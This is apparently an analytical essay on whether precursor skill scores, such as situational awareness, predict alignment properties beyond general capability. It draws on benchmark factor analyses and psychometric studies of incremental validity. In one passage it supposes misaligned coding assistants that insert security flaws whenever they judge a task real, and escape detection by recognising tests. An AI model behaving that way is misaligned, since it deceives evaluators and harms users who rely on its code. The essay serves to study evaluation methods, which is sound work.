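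Kearns also tested how well the model predicts scores on new tasks. Kearns withheld each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the withheld task to learn how those capabilities related to it, and predicted the highest 20 per cent.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
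| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Size alone gave the worst predictions on all 19 tasks. This is better evidence than the factor percentages are that benchmark scores capture something beyond size, since two models of the same size can differ in ways that carry over from one task to another.

The advantage of structured capabilities over principal components is much less certain. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 64 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good. One task, temporal sequences, accounts for about 70 per cent of the difference in average error. Kearns's results therefore don't give a strong reason to abandon principal components when controlling for general capability.

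### Old and new models in one sample

Benchmarks also correlate more strongly when a sample mixes models released years apart. Krakauer examined how much this contributes to the general factor, using a table of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the scores missing. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

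The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance across these 19 models. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and subtracted it, leaving how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The mixture of old and new models thus explains part of the factor, but not most of it. Models that are above the trend in mathematics are usually above it in coding and science as well.

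Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened, based on a separate analysis of each period using four of the same five benchmarks (all but GPQA).

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models, and a single unusual one could have produced it. Krakauer acknowledges that four is too few for a statistical test.

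The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is based on slightly more data. Krakauer attributes it to specialisation by developers, arguing that models within a period are too close in age for the general upward trend to matter. However, the earlier period lasts thirteen months and the later one six, so the later models may have been closer together in general ability.

The first component's share can change with the spread of general ability among the models, even if the specific skills stay the same. Suppose every test score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated skill specific to that test, and that the general ability has nine times the variance of each specific skill. Any two tests then correlate at 9/10, or 0.90. With four tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + 3r)/4, which here is about 92 per cent. If the models are closer together in general ability, so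 that its variance is only three times that of each specific skill, the correlation falls to 3/4 and the first component's share to 81 per cent. These shares are almost exactly Krakauer's two figures.

For precursor scores, the fall in the general factor's share may matter more than its cause. Among models of similar general ability, specific skills account for a larger share of the differences, whether or not developers have begun to specialise, so a precursor score can add more information.

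Krakauer looks for specialisation more directly by removing the first component from the five-benchmark table and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as a trade-off between skills that general ability masks.

The average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the arithmetic would have forced it close to −0.25 anyway. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, between 0.44 and 0.46, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five rescaled scores. A model with scores of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 would be left with 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20. These remainders always add up to zero, so a model above its own average on some tests must be below it on others.

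The exact figure follows from the variance of that sum. Suppose the remainders on each test have variance v, and that the average covariance between two tests is c (a covariance is a correlation before rescaling). The variance of the sum contains five variances and twenty covariances, because each of the ten pairs counts twice. Since the sum is always zero, its variance is zero as well:

5v + 20c = 0

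The average correlation is c/v, which is −1/4. With K equally weighted tests, it is −1/(K − 1). Models with no trade-offs, only random strengths and weaknesses around a common level, would give the same result.

Individual correlations can still be informative if they are far from −0.25. After the first component is removed, MATH and GPQA correlate at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA at −0.80. This suggests a contrast between hard reasoning and more routine mathematics and coding, but the contrast concerns only the remaining tenth of the variance, and parts of it are unstable. When Krakauer analysed the two middle periods separately, with seven models in each, the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from +0.92 to +0.13, while the one between GSM8K and GPQA barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77.

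Krakauer tested whether a second component was larger than chance would produce and found that it was not. The second component could not have passed this test, because the five rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 5 and the first component accounted for 4.5 of it. That left 0.5, and the second component needed about 1.5 to pass. The result is therefore no evidence that the general factor is the only one.

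### Narrower abilities alongside the factor

Researchers have since extended the Epoch index from one dimension to four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent work, and older question-answering tests. The four-dimensional version predicts withheld scores much better than a single dimension does. But the analysis includes human test-takers, so this doesn't prove that language models on their own need four dimensions. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking could fit both groups.

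The extension also has little data for separating abilities. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, or about six for each test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill, and that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. The older question-answering axis is partly an artefact, because nobody has run its most typical tests on the newest models.

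Hardy and colleagues had far more data, with answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard's six benchmarks. They compared six accounts of how abilities might be organised. In a bifactor model, the one they preferred, every answer depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to the benchmark:

answer ≈ a × general factor + b × benchmark factor + noise

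The benchmark factors are uncorrelated with the general factor and with one another, so each represents what its benchmark measures beyond general capability. In the table below, misfit is the gap between the correlations in the data and those a structure implies, so lower is better. Prediction is the chance that a structure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, when both were left out of the fitting.

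| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that all depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A single general factor does worse than the bifactor model on both measures, so the benchmarks seem to contain narrower abilities. It is less clear how those abilities relate to the general factor, because the structure in which benchmark factors depend on it does almost as well. Hardy and colleagues caution that bifactor models are known to overstate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has established whether they also do so for language models. They also found that flexible structures still fitted well after they randomly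 reassigned questions to benchmarks, so part of what a benchmark factor captures may have little to do with the skill the benchmark is named after.

The most useful result for precursor skills concerns instruction following, which one of the six benchmarks measures. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor changes with model size and type of tuning. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units but changed the instruction-following factor by only −0.08. Tuning a model to follow instructions raised the instruction-following factor by 1.82 units and slightly lowered the general factor. The method alone does not explain the lack of a size effect, since the factor for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52 units with the same increase in size.

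At least after controlling for general capability, this skill behaved as a skill would in Burnham's contingent world. Developers trained for it specifically, and it moved separately from the general factor. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the data are observational and the leaderboard's tuning labels are unreliable. Tuning also seems to affect which tests a model does well on more than its overall performance. The type of tuning explained 1.9 per cent of the variance in scores through its effect on a model's overall level, and 4.9 per cent by helping on some benchmarks more than on others.

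Narrow abilities are hard to measure once the general factor is accounted for. In samples of questions from each benchmark, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, meaning that 85 per cent of its variance was not measurement noise. Reliability was 0.68 for the instruction-following factor, 0.62 for the mathematics factor, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four. Longer tests would raise these figures, but a precursor test might measure a real and separate skill and still produce mostly noise when researchers use it to compare models of equal general capability.

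## What it means for a precursor score to add information

A precursor score can add information in three senses. Distinctness means the score varies reliably among models of equal general capability. Incremental prediction means the score improves the prediction of an alignment property, such as honesty under pressure, over a prediction that already uses general capability. Better projection means a trend fitted against the precursor will still hold for stronger models when a trend fitted against general capability fails. Evidence for one sense can be poor evidence for another.

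### Three claims about one score

Splitting a precursor score into parts makes the claims easier to separate:

P = wG + U + E

The precursor score is P = wG + U + E. G is the model's general capability, and w is the rate at which the precursor score rises with G. U is the specific part, meaning how much better or worse the model is at this skill than its general capability would suggest. E is noise, which varies between runs of the same test. Subtracting wG from P leaves the residual score, U + E.

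An alignment property can depend on the same ingredients:

A = aG + bU + remainder

The noise doesn't appear here, because an accident of testing has no effect on how honest a model is.

Distinctness depends on the size of U, the specific part of a score's variance. In Apollo's precursor scores, the general index left 33 per cent of the variance unexplained, and this remainder consists of U and noise (E). If the scores had a reliability of 0.90, noise would account for 10 per cent of the variance and U for 23 per cent. With a reliability of 0.70, U would account for only about 3 per cent.

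Educational testers face a similar problem when they decide whether to report a geometry mark alongside a total mathematics mark. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) describes a value-added ratio that compares how well each mark predicts a student's true level in geometry. A ratio below one means that the total mark predicts that level better.

A precursor score with reliability R accounts for a share R of the variance in the true skill. If it correlates at r with a general score from separate tests, the general score accounts for a share r²/R. The precursor score is therefore the better guide to the skill only if R is larger than r. Apollo's precursor tests correlate at 0.816 with the general index, so they would need a reliability above 0.816 to estimate a model's precursor skills more accurately than the index does.

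Incremental prediction concerns b, the link between the specific part and the alignment property. A skill can be distinct from general capability and still not help predict that property. For example, one of two equally capable models may consistently write much better Welsh than the other, but this probably won't help anyone predict which of them lies.

Better projection depends on whether the weights stay the same in new models. For comparison, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower. Among towns, altitude and pressure are so closely related that a barometer adds almost nothing to a prediction of the boiling point from altitude. In an airliner at 11,000 metres, however, a prediction from altitude would be about 63°C, but water actually boils at about 93°C because the cabin is pressurised to roughly the level of a 2,000-metre mountain. Pressure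 is the better predictor in the airliner, even though it added almost nothing among the towns.

Suppose that honesty likewise depends on the precursor skill, falling by a fixed amount for each unit of the skill. The slope of honesty against general capability then depends on w. If developers start to train the skill directly, or to suppress it, w changes and the old trend against general capability fails, while the trend against the skill still holds. If honesty instead depends directly on general capability, the same change breaks the trend against the skill. If the two scores rise together in all current models, we can't tell from their data which one honesty depends on.

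Precursor scores are also harder to use when forecasting for models that don't exist yet, because forecasters must first project the score itself, and general capability has a much longer record to extrapolate from. For a finished model awaiting release, testers can measure both.

### Incremental validity

Psychologists call incremental prediction "incremental validity" and have decades of experience testing for it. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to Sechrest. He argued in 1963 that a test meant for practical use should improve on the predictions psychologists could already make from a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, rather than just on chance. Preferably, it should also improve on cheaper tests. For a language model, the equivalent of the case history is its general capability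 score, which outsiders can often calculate from published benchmark results.

Later writers made the standard harder to meet. Wiggins pointed out in 1973 that an improvement may be too small to justify the cost of the test. Anastasi warned that when an outcome is very rare, even a valid test is likely to add extremely little. Her warning applies to scheming if few of the tested models scheme. Hunsley and Meyer also distinguish these applied uses from conceptual ones, in which researchers want to know whether a test measures something that existing tests miss. A precursor score might do that even if it is useless for release decisions.

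One study they describe resembles the problem with language models. Watkins and Glutting predicted school achievement from children's scores on the subtests of an intelligence test. They started with each child's average score, then added how widely the scores were scattered, then the shape of the profile, meaning which subtests were high and which were low. The average predicted achievement in reading and mathematics. Adding scatter did not significantly improve the prediction, but adding shape did. A child's average corresponds to a model's general capability score, and the shape of the profile to the model's narrower strengths. The samples were large, though, so even a small improvement could have been statistically significant.

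### A worked case

Suppose that in a large sample of models, general capability correlates at 0.60 with an alignment property, a precursor score correlates at 0.65 with the same property, and the two predictors correlate at 0.90 with each other. We can learn little from the precursor's higher correlation alone about what it adds beyond general capability.

If the precursor were related to the property only because both are related to general capability, the two would still correlate, at 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. The observed correlation is 0.11 higher. A partial correlation rescales this excess to allow for how much of each measure general capability leaves unexplained:

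partial correlation = (r(PA) − r(GA) × r(GP)) / √((1 − r(GA)²) × (1 − r(GP)²))

Here r(PA) is the correlation between the precursor and the alignment property, r(GA) the one between general capability and the property, and r(GP) the one between the two predictors. General capability leaves 64 per cent of the variance in the property unexplained and 19 per cent of the variance in the precursor, so

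partial correlation = 0.11 / √(0.64 × 0.19) = 0.11 / 0.35 ≈ 0.32

The square of 0.32 is about 0.10, so the precursor accounts for a tenth of the variance that general capability left unexplained. A tenth of 64 per cent is about 6 points, which raises the variance explained from 36 to about 42 per cent. Among models of equal general capability, one whose precursor score is higher by one standard deviation of the residual score would be expected to score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the alignment property.

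The amount credited to each predictor depends on which one the analyst uses first:

| Order | First predictor explains | Second predictor adds |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, then precursor | 36.0% | 6.4% |
| Precursor, then general capability | 42.3% | 0.1% |

The total is the same whichever predictor is entered first. Either predictor could account for nearly 36 points of it, and the analysis assigns all of those points to the one entered first. The same result can therefore support a sceptic, because the precursor adds only 6 points to general capability, or a supporter, because general capability adds almost nothing to the precursor.

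### The same dispute about human abilities

Since Spearman's time, psychologists have argued about whether narrower abilities, such as verbal or spatial skill, predict success at work beyond general intelligence. *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* (Kell and Lang, 2017) reviews the argument. Researchers usually test this by predicting performance from general intelligence first and then adding the narrower abilities. Lang and others pooled data on a German intelligence test and found that general intelligence explained 19 per cent of the variance in job performance, and the narrower abilities explained another 4.4 percentage points. Results like this led Ree and colleagues to conclude that predicting performance takes not much more than general intelligence.

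Kell and Lang object that putting general intelligence first is a choice that gives it all the shared variance. They favour relative importance analysis, which divides the shared variance between the predictors. This method ranked verbal comprehension above general intelligence in the German data, and spatial ability above general intelligence for two of three measures of performance in a sample of 4,039 American soldiers.

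Their most striking example comes from foreign-language training in the US military. A language aptitude test did not improve predictions of success once researchers had accounted for general intelligence and the other narrow scores, but it ranked as the best predictor in a relative importance analysis.

Both results can be true because the two analyses measure different things. Relative importance analysis shows how much of the total prediction can reasonably be attributed to each score. It doesn't show whether someone who already has the other scores would learn anything from one more. Kell and Lang recommend putting general intelligence first where a selection system already measures it. General capability scores are already available for most important language models, so incremental prediction is the fairer test of a precursor. A high rank for situational awareness in a relative importance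 analysis therefore wouldn't refute the sceptic.

Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) present much stronger evidence in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* that narrower abilities add information beyond general intelligence. They argue that earlier studies found little added information because those studies tested abilities closely tied to general intelligence, such as verbal and quantitative skill. Including a wider range of abilities raised the variance explained by 16 percentage points for performance of job tasks, 33 for success in training and 9 for helpful behaviour beyond the job description. The abilities that added most, including general knowledge and processing speed, were among those least correlated with general intelligence.

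Some of these gains probably come from a poor measure of general intelligence. In that analysis, general intelligence was measured with separate tests and explained only 12 per cent of the variance in training success. Nye and colleagues also estimated general intelligence from what the narrower tests had in common. That estimate alone had a standardised coefficient of 0.57, which implies that it explained about 32 per cent of the variance. With this better measure, adding the narrower abilities raised the total to 37 per cent, a gain of about 5 points instead of 33 and close to the German result.

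The way researchers construct the general score can also understate what narrower abilities add. Nye and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using the first principal component as the measure of general intelligence, because a component contains some of each test's specific variance as well as the variance the tests share. If an analyst includes a precursor test among the benchmarks used to calculate the component, part of U will end up in G. Leaving the precursor test out of the general score avoids this.

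*Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (Cucina, Byle and Burtnick, 2025) supports the sceptics. It used data on about 35,000 American graduates who had taken 59 ability tests at school. Hardly any of the narrower abilities improved the prediction of university grades beyond general intelligence, the exception being a grammar test, which helped modestly. This study also measured general intelligence as the first principal component, but with 59 tests, that component could not have absorbed much of any single test's specific variance.

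The outcome in that study, a grade average, may have favoured general intelligence because it covers many subjects, so strengths in one tend to cancel out weaknesses in another. Outcomes such as honesty under pressure or hiding a fault from testers are narrower, and a narrower skill could matter more to them. But in people, matching an ability to an outcome doesn't reliably improve prediction. Nye and colleagues found that narrower abilities predicted performance about equally well whether or not the job called for them. The case for precursor scores depends on such a match, because researchers choose skills that the misbehaviour requires.

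Cucina and colleagues found that conscientiousness improved the prediction of grades beyond general intelligence alone, although its own correlation with grades was only 0.17. Conscientiousness is a tendency rather than an ability. For language models, a measure of how often a model acts on the belief that it is being tested might likewise add more information beyond general capability than a measure of how well it can recognise a test.

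### The relabelling argument

The sceptic's case, that a precursor score only renames general capability, rests on three premises:

1. One factor accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores.
2. Precursor tests load heavily on that factor, meaning that they correlate strongly with it.
3. A test that loads heavily on the factor has nothing useful left once the factor is known.

On this view, a plot against a precursor skill is the plot against scale with its horizontal axis stretched in some places and squeezed in others.

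The conclusion follows if the precursor score is a strictly increasing function of general capability. Suppose that models with general scores of 120, 130, 140 and 150 always score 50, 52, 60 and 90 on situational awareness. Each score then determines the other. If misbehavior starts at an awareness score of 60, it also starts at a general score of 140. Any rule based on awareness has an exact equivalent based on general capability, though at most one of the two will look like a straight line.

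Researchers already disagree about how far apart to place models on the general capability axis. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores show which model is better much more reliably than they show by how much. Claude Opus 4.6 has a METR time horizon of 719 minutes, up from 293 minutes for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Measured in minutes, that increase is larger than all the progress before it, whereas the Epoch index shows steady improvement. The essay regards the METR and Epoch charts as essentially the same picture with a transformed axis.

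If honesty has a straight-line relationship with awareness but a curved one with general capability, a test of incremental prediction that fits only straight lines will make awareness appear to add information, even when each score can be calculated exactly from the other. Fitting a curve for general capability removes this false improvement in prediction.

Precursor scores don't follow general capability exactly, as Apollo's correlation of 0.816 shows. A sceptic can attribute the remaining variance to noise, or accept that some of it is real but argue that it is too small to matter. The second argument depends on the assumption that a score that loads heavily on the general factor adds nothing useful beyond it.

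### How much room a heavy loading leaves

In the worked case, the precursor score could add a great deal of information despite its correlation of 0.90 with general capability. Since a partial correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, the precursor's correlation with the alignment property could be anything from 0.19 (0.54 − 0.35) to 0.89 (0.54 + 0.35). At the top of that range, the two predictors together would explain all the variance in the property, compared with 36 per cent for general capability alone. The size of the precursor's specific part limits how much models of equal general capability can differ in the skill, but it doesn't determine how closely those differences are related to their behaviour.

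Principal components illustrate the same point. If an analyst combines rescaled scores for awareness and general capability that correlate at 0.90, the first component is their sum, with 95 per cent of the variance, and the second is their difference, with 5 per cent. Suppose testers match their tests to a model's general capability, so that the model escapes detection mainly when it recognises tests better than they expected. Escaping detection would then depend on the difference between the two scores, and the first component would be nearly useless for predicting it despite holding most of the variance.

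Statisticians disagree about how often this happens. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) calls it a misconception that components with little variance are rarely useful for prediction, and gives four examples in which they matter. Mosteller and Tukey (1977) thought such components were unlikely to be important because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean" (quoted in *Principal Components Regression, Pt.1*).

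Four examples are enough to show that the premise is sometimes false, but not that it usually is. An analyst calculates the components without looking at the outcome, so the largest component won't necessarily predict the outcome best. Ruan and colleagues found that programming skill counted heavily towards language models' performance as agents, even though the components that emphasise it are small.

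Thresholds are another reason why small differences in a skill could matter. For example, three misaligned coding assistants could have the same general capability and each insert a security flaw whenever it believes that a task is real. Their developer gives each one 100 tests. The first assistant mistakes 5 per cent of tests for real work, the second 1 per cent and the third 0.1 per cent. Their chances of passing every test are 0.95¹⁰⁰, 0.99¹⁰⁰ and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6, 37 and 90 per cent. Although they differ by less than five percentage points in how well they recognise tests, the developer would almost certainly catch the first and probably release the third, a difference that their general capability scores would not predict.

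If no existing model has come near such a threshold, awareness scores may predict nothing now and still be useful later. They would then fail a test of incremental prediction but might still improve projections.

### The sceptic's reply

Simplicity is still a reason to prefer the general axis when researchers measure many properties, because one score can serve for honesty, scheming and all the others. Each misbehaviour might need its own precursor skill, and among many candidate skills, some will seem to improve a prediction by chance. But in the worked case, a researcher who wanted a single axis for that one property would do better with the precursor, which explains 42 per cent of the variance on its own.

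The improvement may also disappear in practice, because a regression chooses the best possible weights for the two scores, while decision-makers often use cruder methods. According to *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017), the value of a second predictor can vanish when an organisation weights both equally or makes candidates pass one test after another. In the worked case, adding the two scores with equal weight would explain 41 per cent of the variance, slightly less than the precursor alone. A developer that tested awareness only in models above a certain level of general capability would also be applying one test after another, so a gain estimated by regression might not carry over to its release decisions.

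The most serious objection is that the apparent gain may come from error in the general score. Any index measures general capability imperfectly, so a precursor test can appear to add information simply by measuring general capability again. This could explain the worked case. Suppose the awareness test measures general capability perfectly, and the general index is a noisy measure that correlates with it at 0.90. If true general capability correlates with honesty at 0.65, the noisy index should correlate with honesty at 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585, very close to the 0.60 in the example. The precursor would then add about 8 points, slightly more than in the worked case, without measuring any separate skill. A sceptic can therefore ask for a better general score, based on more benchmarks and more than one component, and predict that the gain will shrink, as it did in the data that Nye and colleagues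 analysed.

### Explaining without predicting better

The same correlations fit another account, in which general capability affects honesty only by improving situational awareness. The correlation between general capability and honesty would again be 0.90 × 0.65. The sceptic treats awareness as only another name for general capability, whereas on this account it is the reason general capability matters.

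In an analysis of human job performance, Hunter (1986) found that general cognitive ability correlated at 0.80 with job knowledge, and job knowledge correlated at 0.80 with performance. If ability worked only by helping people learn the job, it should have correlated at 0.64 with performance. The actual figure was 0.75, so Hunter concluded that ability also helps directly. By these figures, adding job knowledge to ability would raise the variance explained from 56 to 67 per cent. Job knowledge can help explain why ability predicts performance and still improve the prediction, because equally able workers don't all know the job equally well.

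If every worker had learned as much as their ability allowed, job knowledge would have added nothing to a prediction of performance based on ability. It could still have been the main reason able workers performed better, and training would still have improved their work. Air pressure has the same relationship to altitude. Once a town's altitude is known, measuring its air pressure adds almost nothing to a prediction of the temperature at which water boils there. But pressure determines the boiling point, which a cook in a mountain village can raise by using a pressure cooker.

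A precursor skill could produce a behaviour without improving predictions of it, because the skill rises in step with general capability. Comparing more models won't reveal the skill's role if the two rise together in all of them. Researchers would have to change a precursor skill, such as situational awareness, without changing the model's general capability, and see whether the behaviour changes.

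## How a test of added information can mislead

Experiments that change a precursor skill without changing general capability are hard to run, so most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models. Researchers usually calculate the partial correlation between a precursor score and an alignment property, controlling for general capability. This calculation can show added information where there is none, or fail to show it where it exists. Psychologists have known about most of these problems for decades. Some are worse for language models because there are few models to compare and many are closely related.

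### An imperfect measure of general capability

The sceptic's objection about error in the general score applies whenever an analyst controls for a noisy measure. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, so they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature correctly reduces the correlation to −0.02. But if the analyst has only people's ratings of how hot each day felt, with a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation is still 0.33, and ice-cream sales seem to add information about deaths. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a false association of this kind in 92 per cent of the runs.

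To see how large the effect could be for a precursor score, suppose that true general capability correlates at 0.90 with the score and at 0.60 with honesty, and that the precursor adds nothing. The precursor and honesty then correlate at 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, and controlling for true capability would leave a partial correlation of zero. The analyst, however, has only an index of capability with a reliability of 0.80. Noise multiplies each of the index's correlations by √0.80, or 0.894:

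index and precursor: 0.90 × 0.894 = 0.805

index and honesty: 0.60 × 0.894 = 0.537

The index therefore accounts for a correlation of only 0.805 × 0.537 = 0.432 between the precursor and honesty, which leaves 0.108. It also leaves 35.2 per cent of the variance in the precursor and 71.2 per cent of the variance in honesty unexplained, so

false partial correlation = 0.108 / √(0.352 × 0.712) ≈ 0.22

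Testing more models makes the false result more likely to appear statistically significant. A conventional test would find it significant in about 14 per cent of samples of 20 models, 87 per cent of samples of 200, and nearly all samples of 1,000.

Two noisy tests of the same ability can each appear to add information beyond the other. In an example from Westfall and Yarkoni, each test has a reliability of 0.80, and the ability correlates at 0.50 with the outcome. With 300 observations, an analyst would wrongly conclude more than 65 per cent of the time that the tests measure different things. Finding that situational awareness and a general index both help to predict honesty is therefore weak evidence that situational awareness is distinct from general capability.

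A reliability of 0.80 isn't an especially pessimistic assumption. Hardy and colleagues estimated 0.85 for the general factor in their samples of benchmark questions, which would still produce a false partial correlation of 0.17 in this example. Precision can also vary from model to model. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the median standard error of a capability score is 0.187 among the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 among the strongest fifth, mainly because of differences in how many benchmarks each model was tested on. The error variance is about five times as large for the weakest models, so an index that controls well for general capability among leading models may do so poorly among the rest.

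The remedy is a latent-variable model, which estimates relationships between the underlying abilities instead of between the scores. It requires several separate measures of general capability. The model treats each measure as true capability plus noise, and estimates the amount of noise from how closely the measures agree. In the example, it would in effect divide the index's two correlations by 0.894, which restores them to 0.90 and 0.60. Their product is 0.54, which accounts for the whole correlation between the other two scores, so the false partial correlation disappears.

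Westfall and Yarkoni compared ordinary regression with a latent-variable model on data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Psychologists think that three of the traits, including extraversion, are the same in both questionnaires. Yet in ordinary regression, each questionnaire's version of a trait seemed to add information beyond the other's about many everyday behaviours. This almost never happened in the latent-variable model.

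An analyst with only one index can still assume a range of reliabilities and find the one at which the finding disappears. In the earlier worked case, the precursor correlated at 0.65 with the alignment property, and the index accounted for 0.54 of that. If the index has reliability R, true capability accounts for 0.54/R. That equals 0.65 when R is 0.83, so the precursor adds information only if the index is more reliable than that.

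A latent-variable model of capability doesn't correct for errors that the precursor test and the honesty test share. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) examined two scores for how hard an image is for a model to learn, and found that their errors correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. Language-model tests can also share errors through their graders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of 56 benchmarks, warns that several of them use the same language model as a judge, so the correlations between them could partly reflect the judge's biases. Researchers can reduce this risk by using different graders for the precursor and the alignment property, and by measuring the two in separate runs.

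### Noise in the residual score

An imperfect capability score can create a false gain, whereas noise in the precursor test tends to hide a real one. A precursor test with a reliability of 0.90 sounds accurate. But if its scores correlate at 0.90 with perfectly measured capability, capability explains 81 per cent of their variance and leaves 19 per cent. Noise makes up 10 per cent of the total, and capability can't explain any of it, so only 9 of the remaining 19 points reflect a separate skill:

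reliability of the residual score = (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 47%

More than half of the variation among equally capable models is therefore noise. The noise reduces the partial correlation to √0.47, or 0.69, of its true value, so a true correlation of 0.46 would appear as 0.32. Tripling the test's length would cut the noise from 10 points to 3.3 and raise the reliability of the residual score to 73 per cent.

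Researchers can easily overestimate reliability by repeating the same test. Kearns distinguishes errors caused by a question, such as one with confusing wording, from errors caused by circumstances, such as the test-taker's tiredness. Repeating a test with the same questions reveals only the errors caused by circumstances.

Prompt format can also have a large effect on scores. Li and Ni compared two small models on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt, but lost by 16.6 points with two. Llama's drop disappeared when they presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation. A precursor test that used only one format could show a gap caused by the format rather than by a difference in skill, and the gap would reappear in every rerun.

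Dividing the partial correlation by 0.69 corrects for the noise if the reliability is known, but an estimated reliability close to zero can make the corrected figure far too large. Li and Ni applied the textbook correction to their two measures of image difficulty, separately for each of 100 categories of image. In 70 categories the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in size, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence ranges. In simulations with 500 units, this cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Few precursor studies will have 500 models, so it is usually safer to report the uncorrected figure together with the reliability of the residual score.

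### Too few independent models

The partial correlation in the worked case was 0.315 before rounding. If it came from 20 models, its 95 per cent confidence interval would be very wide. The usual method, Fisher's transformation, converts 0.315 to 0.327, on a scale where sampling error is roughly normal. With one control variable, the standard error is 1/√(20 − 4) = 0.25. The interval extends 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.49 in each direction, from −0.163 to 0.817, which converts back to correlations of −0.16 to 0.67. The data would be compatible with either no added information or a very large amount.

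Even with a perfect measure of general capability, a study would need about 78 independent models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of this size. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated latent-variable models with noisier measures of a control that was closely related to both the predictor and the outcome. The table gives the approximate sample sizes they needed for the same 80 per cent chance.

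| True partial correlation | Perfect control | Control reliability 0.8 | Control reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

The simulation also assumed a noiseless predictor, so a study with a real precursor test would need more models still.

Models from one family aren't independent data points, because they share training data, methods and a developer. Suppose a company trains all five of its models to admit mistakes, and also trains them on documents about how it tests models. All five may then be unusually honest and unusually good at recognising tests. Their five points on the graph reflect one company's choices, and test awareness need not be related to honesty.

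Similarity within model families can greatly reduce the information in a sample. Suppose a sample has 40 models in eight families of five, and models in the same family correlate at 0.7 in both residual awareness and residual honesty. For estimating the correlation between the two residuals, the 40 models provide about as much information as 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 14, independent models.

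Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, faced an extreme form of this problem. They compared 38 models in pairs to see whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. The 703 pairs look like a large sample, but each model appears in 37 of them. If each model contributes variation with variance a, and each pair adds its own with variance e, the variance of an average over all pairs is

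4a/38 + e/703

The first term shrinks only when the researchers add models, not when they form more pairs from the same models. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole models, each with all its pairs. A precursor study could resample whole families in the same way.

Researchers can also leave out one model family at a time and see whether the result holds. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) did this with 17 families when testing whether proxy benchmarks predict models' scores on native-language tests after controlling for model size and another benchmark. For two of the tests, the association was positive in the full sample but sensitive to which models were included.

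### The shape of the control

Researchers also have to decide what kind of curve relates general capability to the other measures. Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by compressing their responses, after adjusting for how often each character occurs. Responses that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to give the same wrong answers less often, but the strength of this relationship depended on how the researchers controlled for capability.

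| How capability enters the control | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.026 |
| Quadratic curve | −0.110 |
| Ranks | −0.143 |

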